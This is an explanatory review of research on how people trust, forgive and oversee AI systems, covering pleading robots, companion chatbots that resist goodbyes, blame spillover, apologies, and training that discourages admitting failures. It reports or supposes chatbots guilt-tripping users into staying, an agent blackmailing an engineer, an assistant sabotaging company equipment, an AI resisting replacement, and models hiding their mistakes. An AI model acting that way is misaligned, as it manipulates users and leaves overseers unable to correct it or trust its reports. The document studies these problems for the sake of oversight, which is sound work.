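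Giving in was also easy, because leaving the robot on had no consequences for the participants and nobody insisted that they turn it off. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bartneck and colleagues in which the participants were under pressure. It repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter urges people to give a pupil increasingly severe electric shocks, but with a robot as the pupil. The participants showed compassion for the robot, yet all of them went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in the matching experiment with a human pupil, who was only acting. Pity for a machine may therefore have little effect on someone whose employer has told her to shut it down, though it could have more effect on a user at home, who has nobody to answer to.

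### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

People also encounter pleas outside the laboratory, from companion chatbots that companies sell as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to six of these apps. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases on average, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving. The sixth, designed for mental wellbeing, never did.

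De Freitas and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to test whether these replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, and the chatbot answered with one of six scripted replies. After that, they could end the conversation with a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

In a later experiment, another 1,137 people only read a goodbye and one of the replies, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The results of the two experiments are as follows:

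| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a described action, and forbids her to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user is leaving without answering | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
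| Says that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user and begs her to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people on the app longer than a neutral farewell did. The reply hinting that the app had something more to tell them was the most effective, adding 82 seconds without measurably lowering people's opinion of the app. The outright plea added only 26 seconds and left many people wanting to quit. People seem to resent pressure most when they recognise it. They rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but the plea and the reply about grabbing their arm also made them more willing to warn others about the app and to say that its maker deserved to be sued.

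The extra time is a poor measure of compliance, because a person who takes 40 seconds to write "sorry, I really have to go" has stayed longer without agreeing to stay. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, 50 for each manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Over 40% of the answers were polite, rising to 54% for answers to the plea. The neutral farewell wished people a peaceful day and gave them little reason to write anything, so part of the extra time may be due to politeness.

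Questionnaires about why people stayed showed that curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and more words after all five replies, but not why they spent more time, which fits a short burst of protest. About a third of the answers to the grab for the arm were hostile, and one participant asked "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement.

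This seems to contradict the robot experiment, where pity was the most common reason for giving in. But the robot said it was afraid of what would happen to it, while the begging chatbot said only that it existed for the user and needed her. Horstmann and colleagues also reported the reasons of the few people who gave in, whereas De Freitas and colleagues looked for what explained differences across all their participants. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a single short chat doesn't create the closeness that guilt requires. In another experiment, they found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but they didn't test the plea this way. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year might respond to begging very differently.

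### Giving in to a machine one doesn't trust

None of the people in these experiments faced a credible threat of serious harm. At worst, S# could take away points worth a few dollars. The extortionate script affected the participant's chances in a $30 lottery. Nao could not stop anyone from pressing its button, and the chatbot only wrote that it was grabbing people by the arm. An engineer whose agent threatens to publish her customer list would face a more serious threat, as would anyone targeted by the kind of blackmail that some models have attempted in safety tests.

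These experiments also measured compliance and liking more than trust. De Melo and Terada came closest to measuring trust when they collected estimates of the partner's next move, but that partner smiled or frowned and never threatened anyone.

With a serious threat, compliance and trust could even move in opposite directions. Suppose the engineer believes that the agent will publish the list with probability *q* if she revokes its access, and that leaving the access in place would prevent this. Publication would do damage *L*, and leaving the access in place would cost her *C*. She has reason to give in if

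*q* × *L* > *C*

If publication would be 100 times as bad as leaving the agent connected, she has reason to give in once *q* is above 1%. She might therefore comply even if she thinks the threat is almost certainly empty. Taking the threat more seriously lowers her trust in the agent but gives her a stronger reason to comply.

The partners of S# could test its threats at little risk, because a mistake meant only two or three bad rounds out of dozens, and complying gave them a fair deal. The engineer can't test the threat she faces without risking the full threatened loss, and complying leaves a hostile agent with the access that made its threat possible. Her best option is probably to make the threat impossible to carry out before she answers it, for example by cutting the agent's internet connection. If she can't do that and leaves the agent running, an observer who records only her decision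 will group her with the students who felt sorry for a robot.

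## Does one AI's misconduct lower trust in other AIs?

An engineer who disconnects an agent after it threatens her may still have a dozen others running. Some may be copies of the same model, and others may come from a different developer. She has to decide whether the threat should lower her trust in any of them.

Moral spillover occurs when a judgement about one individual carries over to other individuals or to a whole group. For example, Uhlmann and colleagues found that people held a criminal's biological relatives morally responsible for the crime. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments with people in the United States that tested whether judgements about an AI's misconduct also spill over.

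### The assistant that sabotaged its office

In the first experiment, 720 people read a story about an office assistant facing a deadline. Some read that the assistant was human, and others that it was an AI chatbot. In the immoral version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment so that the damage would excuse its late work. This disrupted the whole department, and many employees were scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary work software and nothing went wrong.

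Participants then rated both the assistant and its group, either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, on scales from 1 to 7. Six questions were about how likely each was to act wrongly, for example by doing something illegal against an authority's instructions. Six more were about good acts, such as saving someone at personal risk, and another six were about how much moral concern each deserved.

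The second experiment had 684 participants and used the same story with three changes. The assistant now had a name, Ezal. Participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants. Everyone rated both groups, whichever kind of assistant they had read about.

These are the average scores for wrongdoing:

| Who participants rated | After the neutral story | After the immoral story | Rise |
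|---|---|---|---|
| The unnamed chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The unnamed human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

When the assistants were unnamed, one assistant's misconduct lowered trust in both chatbot and human assistants. The drop was slightly larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

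The double standard in the title comes from the Ezal experiment. When Ezal was an AI, people thought worse of AIs in general. When Ezal was a human, they thought no worse of humans in general. Judging by the published standard errors, the rise of 1.10 for AIs is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a large effect. The difference between AIs and humans was smaller, and accounted for about 4% of the variation left after removing the other factors. People also became less inclined to grant AIs moral concern (4.28 to 3.65), with no significant change for humans. (The averages for good acts are less reliable, because some of the published figures contradict one another.)

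### What the double standard consists of

AIs' reputation fell more than humans' did, but even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, people expected less wrongdoing from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15).

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike, as they tend to see members of any group they don't belong to, but see humans as varied. They would therefore infer little about other humans from one who behaves badly. Manoli and colleagues also suggest that people don't yet have enough experience of AIs to hold settled views about them, which could produce the same pattern without prejudice. Suppose someone has known 1,000 people, of whom 400 behaved badly. One more bad case raises her estimate of the share who behave badly from 40% to 40.06%. If she has known ten AIs, of which one behaved badly, another bad case raises her estimate for AIs from 10% to 18%.

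That reasoning applies to real cases, but Ezal was hypothetical. A story about an imaginary AI gives readers no new evidence about real ones, so strictly speaking, they should not have changed their opinion of either group. The ratings may partly reflect which examples of AI came to mind after the story.

The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because Manoli and colleagues did not test the causes of spillover. They also changed the name, the group and the rating procedure at once, so any of the three could explain why humans in general escaped blame when human assistants hadn't. They measured moral opinions, not trust or reliance. Someone who expects more wrongdoing from AIs will probably trust them less, but no participant had to decide whether to use one.

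One AI's failure seems to lower trust in other AIs even when the failure isn't malicious. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies on the use of AI in government, with 3,724 participants. People generalised from an AI's failure more broadly than from a human's. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from four experiments and attributes it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. Both results agree with the Ezal experiment.

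### Does good conduct spread as well?

In both experiments, Manoli and colleagues compared immoral acts only with neutral ones, so the results can't show whether one AI's good conduct improves the reputation of others, or whether bad conduct affects other AIs' reputations more than good conduct does.

There are reasons to expect one AI's conduct to have some effect on trust in others. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which friendly contact with one member of an outside group often improved people's opinion of the whole group. In the investment game run by Jiang and colleagues, players came to favour the generous bots once an icon identified them. But those players watched many bots over ten rounds, while Manoli and colleagues' participants read about a single act of sabotage. A fair comparison would need one good act and one bad act of similar importance.

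### Who gets the blame?

People may also decide that the AI isn't the guilty party. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts about language models. Early in the interviews, when the questions were general, only about a third of them mentioned bad behaviour by AI. Banks later showed them seven invented conversations, laid out like ChatGPT sessions, and asked whether the AI had behaved well or badly:

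| What the AI does | Participants who called it bad, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Recommends chaos and contradiction to someone structuring a paper | 25 |
| Locks a worker out of leisure functions for 48 hours and promises further restrictions if she tries to override it | 21 |
| Sends military advice over the user's head to senior officers | 20 |
| Wins three suspicious coin tosses against a user who must donate to charity if she loses | 20 |
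| Tells a discouraged user that people may find her exhausting | 16 |
| Invents attractions for a holiday in Hawaii | 15 |
| Reveals that it uses the user's chat history to improve itself and its profitability | 6 |

Banks designed the last conversation as a betrayal, but hardly any participants saw it as one, and none mentioned loyalty. Fifteen had mixed feelings, and six thought the AI had behaved well because it had followed instructions and done its job. Five said the user should not have been surprised. One said, "I think the AI is being AI".

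Participants blamed humans in the other conversations too. Some asked why the user hadn't walked away or written a better prompt, while others held the programmers responsible. Banks's participants blamed users and programmers least for the useless writing advice, which was also the behaviour that the most people condemned.

The lockout comes closest to a threatening signal, because the AI resists being overruled and warns of consequences. Seven participants were unsure about it, mostly because they didn't know whether the worker or a manager had asked for the restrictions. An overseer who reads only the threatening message in a log may not know this either.

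These interviews seem to conflict with the experiments, where people readily held the AI responsible, but the methods differed. Manoli and colleagues' story described the assistant as acting on purpose and included no careless user or negligent programmer. The rating scales didn't cover anyone else either. Banks's participants could blame whomever they liked, and their choice should affect how far distrust spreads. Someone who blames the user has no reason to think worse of any AI, while someone who blames the developer should mainly doubt that developer's other products. Someone who thinks "the AI is being AI" already expects such behaviour from all AIs, so one more case may not lower her opinion further.

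Some participants also said they would have switched to a different model, which suggests they didn't think one AI's failure made all AIs untrustworthy. They could still have thought somewhat worse of AI in general while considering one model better than another. Banks interviewed a small sample with few conservatives and analysed the answers alone, so the counts don't show how common these views are among the public. The interviews do show reactions that the experiments could not record.

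### Judging competence and character

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review research on how people come to trust an AI system. They argue that developers can build a system that deserves trust but can't build the trust itself, because people infer trustworthiness from what they notice. People often make these inferences quickly and automatically, and irrelevant features can mislead them.

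People judge both an AI's performance, meaning whether it is capable and reliable, and its morality, meaning whether it is sincere and follows ethical principles. They can draw moral conclusions even if the AI has no real intentions. Everett and colleagues point out that a system can be highly capable but deceptive, or ethical but unreliable. For instance, better sensors might make autonomous weapons more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust their use in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral.

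How much each kind of inference matters depends on the system. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint covering 20 AI systems, in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps and morality was for autonomous killer drones. An engineer whose agent can delete or publish records has reason to care about both. She should doubt the agent's skill if it corrupts a backup through incompetence, and its character if it threatens to publish the customer list, even if it handles databases well.

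Trust also varies from one AI system to another. Everett and colleagues report that respondents in a survey of 48,340 people trusted AI for healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated 14 kinds of AI separately and attributed more moral agency to the ones that seemed to have more of a mind.

People can trust some AI systems more than others and still lose trust in all of them when one chatbot commits sabotage. For example, a scandal might lower trust in medical AI and in chatbots by one point each, leaving medical AI as far ahead as before. The experiment with unnamed assistants shows both effects, since the wrongdoing score rose by 1.90 for the guilty chatbot and by 1.19 for chatbot assistants. Participants in the Ezal experiment rated "AIs, in general", but it is unclear which systems they pictured. If most of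 them thought of chatbots, we can infer little from the results about whether sabotage by an office assistant would make people doubt a navigation app.

### When is generalising sound?

Whether people overgeneralise AI failures, as Longoni and colleagues say in their subtitle, depends on how similar the systems are. Two human assistants have different brains and histories, but two copies of a language model have identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. People may therefore be right to generalise more from an AI's misconduct than from a human's if the other AIs are copies of it, and wrong if they are unrelated.

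The invented figures used earlier to compare a threat with a promise can show how much this matters. The engineer began with a 5% suspicion that agent A was bad, and a threat in ordinary use raised it to 51%. Suppose she also runs agent B, which has done nothing unusual. Let *s* be the probability that B shares whatever disposition A has. If it doesn't, she is back to her original 5%:

chance that B is bad = *s* × 51% + (1 − *s*) × 5%

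If B certainly shares A's disposition, she should suspect B as much as A, at 51%. If the two have nothing in common, A's threat is no evidence about B. At *s* = 0.3, her suspicion of B rises to about 19%. It passes the 10% threshold from the earlier example once *s* is above about 0.11. She could therefore be right to restrict B even if its connection to A is fairly weak.

For copies of one model, *s* should be high if the threat came from the weights, but may be much lower if it came from A's instructions, files or tools. If A threatened the engineer after taking on the role of a vengeful employee from its files, every copy probably shares that weakness, but a copy that never reads such files may never show it. The engineer can test whether a copy shares the weakness by putting it in the same situation, without real permissions, and seeing whether it makes the same threat.

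Good conduct by one copy is also evidence about the others. A repair is too, if the developer retrains the model and replaces every copy. Dai and colleagues found that people believe AI can't learn from its errors. That belief is roughly right for a model whose weights stay fixed, but it becomes outdated when a new version arrives.

Models from different developers may share training data and methods, so their faults may overlap. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the best models agreed most. Shared training may be one reason, but any system may be likely to give some of these wrong answers. Agreement on wrong answers also doesn't show that models share a tendency to threaten or deceive.

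Models that share a weakness can differ greatly in how strongly they show it. *Study*, a University of Arizona news report by Kelley, describes a test in which seven older models faced repeated false statements in a long conversation. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, but GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. The impossible promises that Tang and colleagues counted were about ten times as common in the small open models as in the frontier model, so anyone judging the frontier model by the small ones would have greatly overestimated how often it made them.

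People can also generalise too far within a single system. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people treat an AI's failure at a task humans find easy as strong evidence that it is bad at everything. This inference works fairly well for humans, who usually fail hard tasks if they fail easy ones, but an AI's abilities don't follow the same order of difficulty. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice AI, potential users lost trust after answers that were less like what a human would say, even though these answers were no more informative about the AI's quality than more humanlike ones.

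## Do people reward an AI for admitting faults and giving honest warnings?

At 14:20 in the invented log, the agent told the engineer that it had copied the March invoices twice and that her dashboard had been wrong since 13:40. She may think less of the agent for making the mistake or more of it for telling her, depending largely on whether she already knew. The admission gives her a new reason to doubt the agent only if she hadn't already spotted the wrong totals. Most research on apologies covers errors that people have already noticed, but oversight depends more on hearing about the ones they haven't.

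### Apologies for errors people have noticed

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot. Participants read conversations in which the chatbot made one of three errors: it gave a user called Alice the wrong time for a reservation, cited a research paper that didn't exist, or suggested nursing and teaching when she had said she liked problem solving and teamwork. Each time, Alice pointed out the problem, and the chatbot apologised and corrected it.

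The apologies came in three styles. A rote apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and the correction. An explanatory apology added a cause, such as overlooking a difference in time zones. An empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and acknowledged the trouble the error might have caused. For every error, participants compared each pair of styles, picking one apology from each pair.

Explanatory apologies did best overall and rote ones worst, but the order depended on the error:

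- For the wrong reservation time, people preferred an explanation to empathy, and empathy to a rote apology.
- For the biased career advice, they preferred empathy to both of the others.
- For the invented paper, none of the differences was statistically significant.

About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. About 12% of those who rejected one complained of excuses or blame-shifting. In the career conversation, the explanation cited stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, and some participants saw this as avoiding responsibility.

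An honest explanation can also reveal that an AI is unreliable. The chatbot said it invented the paper because it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. That is true, and it implies that the chatbot will invent papers again. About 7% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said the explanation made the chatbot less credible, which seems sensible. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the reservation error than after either of the other errors.

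These results show which apology people like best, but not whether apologies increase trust, because every apology came with a successful correction and Ashktorab and colleagues did not test a correction without an apology. Alice had also found each error herself, so the chatbot never admitted one unprompted.

### Failures of skill and failures of integrity

Among people, the value of an apology depends on the kind of fault. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 employees in Switzerland a staged job interview. The interviewer told the candidate that her former employer had accused her of accidentally sending sensitive information to a whole department. The candidate either admitted it and apologised, or denied it and blamed her supervisor's unclear instructions. Participants trusted her more if she apologised, and still did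 after everyone read a flattering news story about her volunteer work.

That was a lapse of competence, but Maliqi and colleagues cite earlier experiments with job candidates in which denial worked better than an apology when the accusation concerned integrity. The beliefs that Reeder and Brewer described may explain the difference. Admitting a mistake reveals little about someone's competence, because capable people make mistakes too, but admitting a gravely dishonest act convinces others that the person is dishonest. If overseers judge AI systems in the same way, an AI system will gain more from denying than from admitting the faults they most need to hear about.

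Research on robots gives similar but less consistent results. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Sebo and colleagues in which an apology helped when people attributed a robot's error to a lack of competence. In another, by Bai and Chen, a robot departed from a person's directions, and trust recovered best when it blamed outside circumstances and worst when it cited a failure of integrity. By contrast, Ashktorab and colleagues cite work in which robots that accepted responsibility kept more trust than robots that shifted the blame. They also cite Kim and Song's finding that taking the blame works better for humanlike agents and blaming circumstances works better for machinelike ones, which might reconcile these results. None of these findings helps an overseer judge whether an explanation is true, and a system at fault can blame circumstances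 as easily as one that isn't.

Webb and colleagues tested a robot that refused an instruction, which is a mild form of resistance to oversight. In their experiment, 38 people played a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to come and help with a fire because it was leading someone out of the building, which the player didn't know. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. It came back after 30 seconds in both versions, and the rest of the game was the same. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 as they went along:

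| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Webb and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional response to a refusal may be separate from the more considered judgement that follows. A longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 points with it. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size.

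The robot's explanation was true, but the players couldn't check it. They would probably also have forgiven an idle robot that gave the same explanation.

### Repeated failures and broken promises

An apology usually implies that the fault won't recur. Webb and colleagues summarise a study by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed repeatedly and tried to repair trust with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully repaired people's trust in the robot's integrity or brought trust back to its original level. Webb and colleagues point out that trust may not have had time to recover between failures.

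When a robot promises to do better and then fails again, people may trust it less because of the broken promise as well as the new mistake. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare two robots that make the same second mistake, only one of which had promised not to. Esterwood and Robert's experiment comes close to this comparison, since their robots kept failing whether they had made promises, apologised, denied fault or explained themselves. But Webb and colleagues report only that every strategy fell short, not whether the robots that promised lost more trust than the others. The game run by Wang and colleagues offers less direct evidence. Students gave very low trustworthiness ratings to the selfish agent, which broke most of its agreements. But each broken agreement also lost them points, so the ratings may reflect the lost points as much as the broken agreements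 themselves.

There is still good reason to judge an act more harshly when it breaks a promise. Suppose the engineer's agent deletes some files without asking. If it had never discussed deletion, it might have misjudged what she wanted. That excuse is much less plausible after its message at 13:05, "I will ask you before I delete anything". Before judging it more harshly, she should check that the agent was able to keep its promise. The chatbots that Tang and colleagues tested promised reminders they had no means of sending, and failing to keep such a promise reveals a limitation, whatever the system's intentions.

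### When an AI reveals its doubts

Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, studied an AI that disclosed a weakness unprompted. Thirty pharmacists did much the same pill-checking task as in the experiment described earlier, with a model that was right in 82 of 100 cases. Half of them also saw a histogram of the model's confidence in the pill's identity, which was solid green when confidence was high and spread into other colours when it was not. The pharmacists again rated their trust after each case.

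The model was most useful when it rejected a wrong drug, which it did 22 times. After these correct rejections, pharmacists' trust rose if they had not been shown the histogram but fell if they had. The histogram showed a mixture of colours in 16 of the 22 cases, and one pharmacist wrote that on seeing this, "I was even less trusting of the AI tool."

The pharmacists' reaction may be reasonable. A model that is right but unsure could easily have been wrong, so its doubt is some evidence that its ability is limited. But the doubt also shows that the system reveals its weaknesses, which an overseer should value. A pharmacist who thought the model less able but more candid had to combine both judgements in one rating on a single trust scale.

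The pharmacists trusted the model more at the end of the session if they had seen the histogram (p = 0.04), but Kim and colleagues used a one-sided test, and the difference would not have been significant in a two-sided test. Average trust over the session did not differ significantly. The higher final rating probably came from the 60 cases in which the model approved a correct drug. In these cases the histogram was solid green, and trust rose more than it did without the display. The pharmacists therefore rewarded the model for showing its confidence, and it was confident most of the time. A model that was uncertain more often might have ended up less trusted for showing it.

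The pharmacists punished misplaced confidence. The model twice approved a wrong drug while the histogram showed high certainty, and pharmacists who saw the histogram lost much more trust in the model than those who didn't. This gives a system some reason not to exaggerate its confidence, but the result comes from two cases per person.

### When an AI corrects a human

An honest warning can also be about someone else's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning a timetable with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first. The adviser then learned of the error by consulting a rule book, asking an AI assistant to check the plan, or receiving an automatic alert from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid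 timetable, and the AI was always right.

Afterwards, participants said how likely they would be to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| How the plan was checked | No error | Error, later corrected | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| By an AI, at the adviser's request | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| By an AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Kim and colleagues confirmed two of their four hypotheses, that errors would lower trust in the adviser and make people less willing to return. They had also expected the AI's role to affect how people divided their trust among the adviser, the AI and the two as a team, and how much trust the adviser lost after an error. The results supported neither hypothesis. The drops in the table get smaller as the AI does more, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough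 to detect only medium-sized effects, so a modest benefit remains possible.

People trusted the AI about as much when it caught the error as when there was no error to catch. Their trust in the adviser and the AI as a team fell on two of three questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants had little to judge the AI by, since they never saw it fail or learned how confident it was. People may also give a checking tool no extra credit for doing what they expect.

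The adviser who worked alone is the most similar to the engineer's agent at 14:20. This adviser found the mistake, told the student and fixed it. Participants rated that adviser's trustworthiness at 64 out of 100 on average, compared with 85 for an adviser who had made no mistake. Kim and colleagues didn't include an adviser who made the same mistake and hid it, which is the comparison an overseer would want. A student who never learned of the mistake would presumably have given a rating close to 85, about 20 points higher than the adviser who admitted it received.

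### How much does an admission reveal?

An overseer has reason to reward an admission if it helps her predict how the system will behave. *From Apology to Action* tested whether apologies predict behaviour. The researchers told two copies of a model how they had supposedly played the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, let each choose whether to apologise, and recorded its next move.

Apologies predicted different behaviour in different models. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated next about 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. Mistral Large 3 showed the opposite pattern after both players had defected, cooperating 49% of the time with an apology and 94% without. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised for defecting and almost always cooperated afterwards. Their apologies were reliable, but an overseer who already knew which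 model it was would learn little more from them.

The researchers also let the models offer compensation by taking over part of the partner's penalty. According to the theory of costly signals, an apology with compensation should be more trustworthy. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Mistral offered compensation in all 30 trials but cooperated on the next move in only 18. Claude offered it in 14 trials and then cooperated in 5. This is a weak test of the theory because the game ended after that move and the transferred penalties never affected anything.

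Admissions of failure can be just as hard to interpret. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on puzzles that require combining four numbers to reach a target. They started with a version that already reported many of its failures and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. The score depended on whether the model solved the puzzle, not on whether it admitted a failure.

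Feng and colleagues repeated this training 20 times. The resulting models were similarly capable, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

This makes it hard for an overseer to judge an answer that comes without an admission of failure, unless she knows how often the model admits its failures. Suppose a model solves 42% of its puzzles and never reports a failure that didn't happen. If it admits 90% of its failures, an answer without an admission is correct about 88% of the time. If it admits 26%, such an answer is correct only about half the time.

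Changes as small as how the computer rounded its calculations could cause these differences. A harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", was equally erratic, appearing in anywhere from none to 90% of answers. When Feng and colleagues gave the model an explicit rule for when to use the phrase, nearly every retrained version followed it perfectly. Chance may therefore partly explain why a model readily admits its failures, and a later version may stop doing so while its test scores stay the same. The puzzle results provide little evidence about how common this is in commercial systems, and smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show the same large spread.

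### How punishing admissions teaches concealment

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their output. If the raters mark down an honest admission, they may discourage the next one. The argument goes as follows:

1. The agent makes a mistake that the engineer hasn't noticed. It can admit the mistake or keep quiet.
2. The engineer deducts *F* points for a mistake, whether the agent admits it or she discovers it later. Admitting it therefore costs *F*.
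3. She discovers a hidden mistake with probability *d*. Keeping quiet therefore costs *d* × *F* on average, which is less than *F* unless she discovers every one.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common, so the agent admits fewer of its mistakes.
5. The engineer now hears of fewer mistakes. If she concludes that the agent has improved and checks it less often, *d* falls and keeping quiet pays even better.

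With *F* at 10 points and *d* at 30%, the agent loses 10 points for an admitted mistake and 3 on average for a hidden one. The engineer's rule therefore favours concealment, even if she thinks it fair to treat both alike. This can happen without the agent wanting to deceive her.

Feng and colleagues found a similar pressure in training that involved no human raters. Their method gave each whole answer one score, so when an answer failed, the score also penalized the words admitting the failure. In all 517 groups of answers that allowed a comparison, the scoring discouraged reporting. In a small pilot with three pairs of training runs, exempting the admission from this penalty raised the disclosure rate by 19 percentage points on average.

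Other influences can outweigh this pressure. The 20 retrained models admitted 63% of their failures on average, down from 68% before the training, but half of them admitted more than the original model. Larger follow-up experiments also did not show that shielding admissions makes models report more consistently. None of these experiments trained a model on human raters' reactions. The students' harsh judgement of the adviser suggests that raters would penalise admissions, but it is unknown how much concealment this would teach.

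### Crediting the report and dealing with the fault

Forgiving whatever the agent admits is also dangerous. The March invoices would still be wrong. An agent that escaped all penalties by confessing would have little reason to be careful, and one that earned points for confessing might make small mistakes in order to report them. Some admissions also reveal a continuing threat. If an agent truthfully says it would resist replacement, the engineer would be reckless to thank it and carry on as before.

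She can avoid both dangers by responding separately to the report and to the fault. She still deducts *F* for the mistake, but adds a credit *r* if the agent reported it accurately before she found it. An admitted mistake then costs *F* − *r*. This has to be less than the average cost of a hidden mistake, *d* × *F*, but more than zero, so that the agent still does best by making no mistake at all. Both conditions hold if

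(1 − *d*) × *F* < *r* < *F*

In the example, the credit has to be between 7 and 10 points. At 8 points, the agent loses nothing for clean work, 2 points for an admitted mistake and an average of 3 for a hidden one. The agent now loses slightly less for a mistake than before, so she shouldn't give more credit than necessary. She can give less if she checks more often. If she discovered 60% of hidden mistakes, any credit above 4 points would be enough. She should also confirm each report before crediting it, which she could do here by comparing the invoices with the dashboard.

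There is some evidence that rewarding a model for reporting its faults works. Feng and colleagues cite work by Joglekar and colleagues in which direct rewards were effective. In Feng and colleagues' own experiments with programming tasks, such rewards could increase or restore reporting only if the model still reported occasionally, because a model that never reports cannot be rewarded for it. Developers who punish admissions for long enough may therefore find the habit hard to bring back.

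Feng and colleagues also tried to preserve disclosure without scoring it, by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on puzzles it had failed. This roughly halved the variation in disclosure between retrained versions, but the small model also solved fewer puzzles.

The engineer still needs to correct the totals, find out why the agent copied the invoices twice, and perhaps withdraw its permission to edit them. If the agent learns only from its scores, she can do all of this and still reward it for reporting the fault. A system that wanted to keep its permissions would be harder to manage, because losing them would punish it for telling the truth. In that case, rewarding honest reports would not be enough, and she would also need checks that would uncover the fault whether or not the system reported it.

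## Do overseers notice when a pleasant, plausible output is wrong?

When an agent doesn't report a mistake, the engineer has to find evidence of it outside the agent's message. Negativity bias can't protect her from a message like the flattering one imagined earlier, which hid a corrupt backup, because such a message contains no bad news.

### An agent with hidden bugs

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked its work less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry and when it had already succeeded several times. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only afterwards, including one who said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Several said they kept prompting the AI and approving its steps but looked only at whether the end result seemed to work.

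In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before they could hand in each task, the code had to pass a set of automatic checks. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

Each person received two tasks of each of the following kinds:

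- The agent wrote correct code, which passed the checks.
- The agent wrote code with a silent defect, which also passed.
- The agent wrote code with a visible failure. The checks failed, and a comment pointed to the problem.

Passing the checks was therefore weak evidence that the code was right. Correct code and silently defective code were equally common and both passed, so code that passed at the first attempt was wrong half the time. (Participants did not know this proportion.)

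Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified the visible failures, but there is no comparable rate for those failures because participants could not submit code until it passed the checks.

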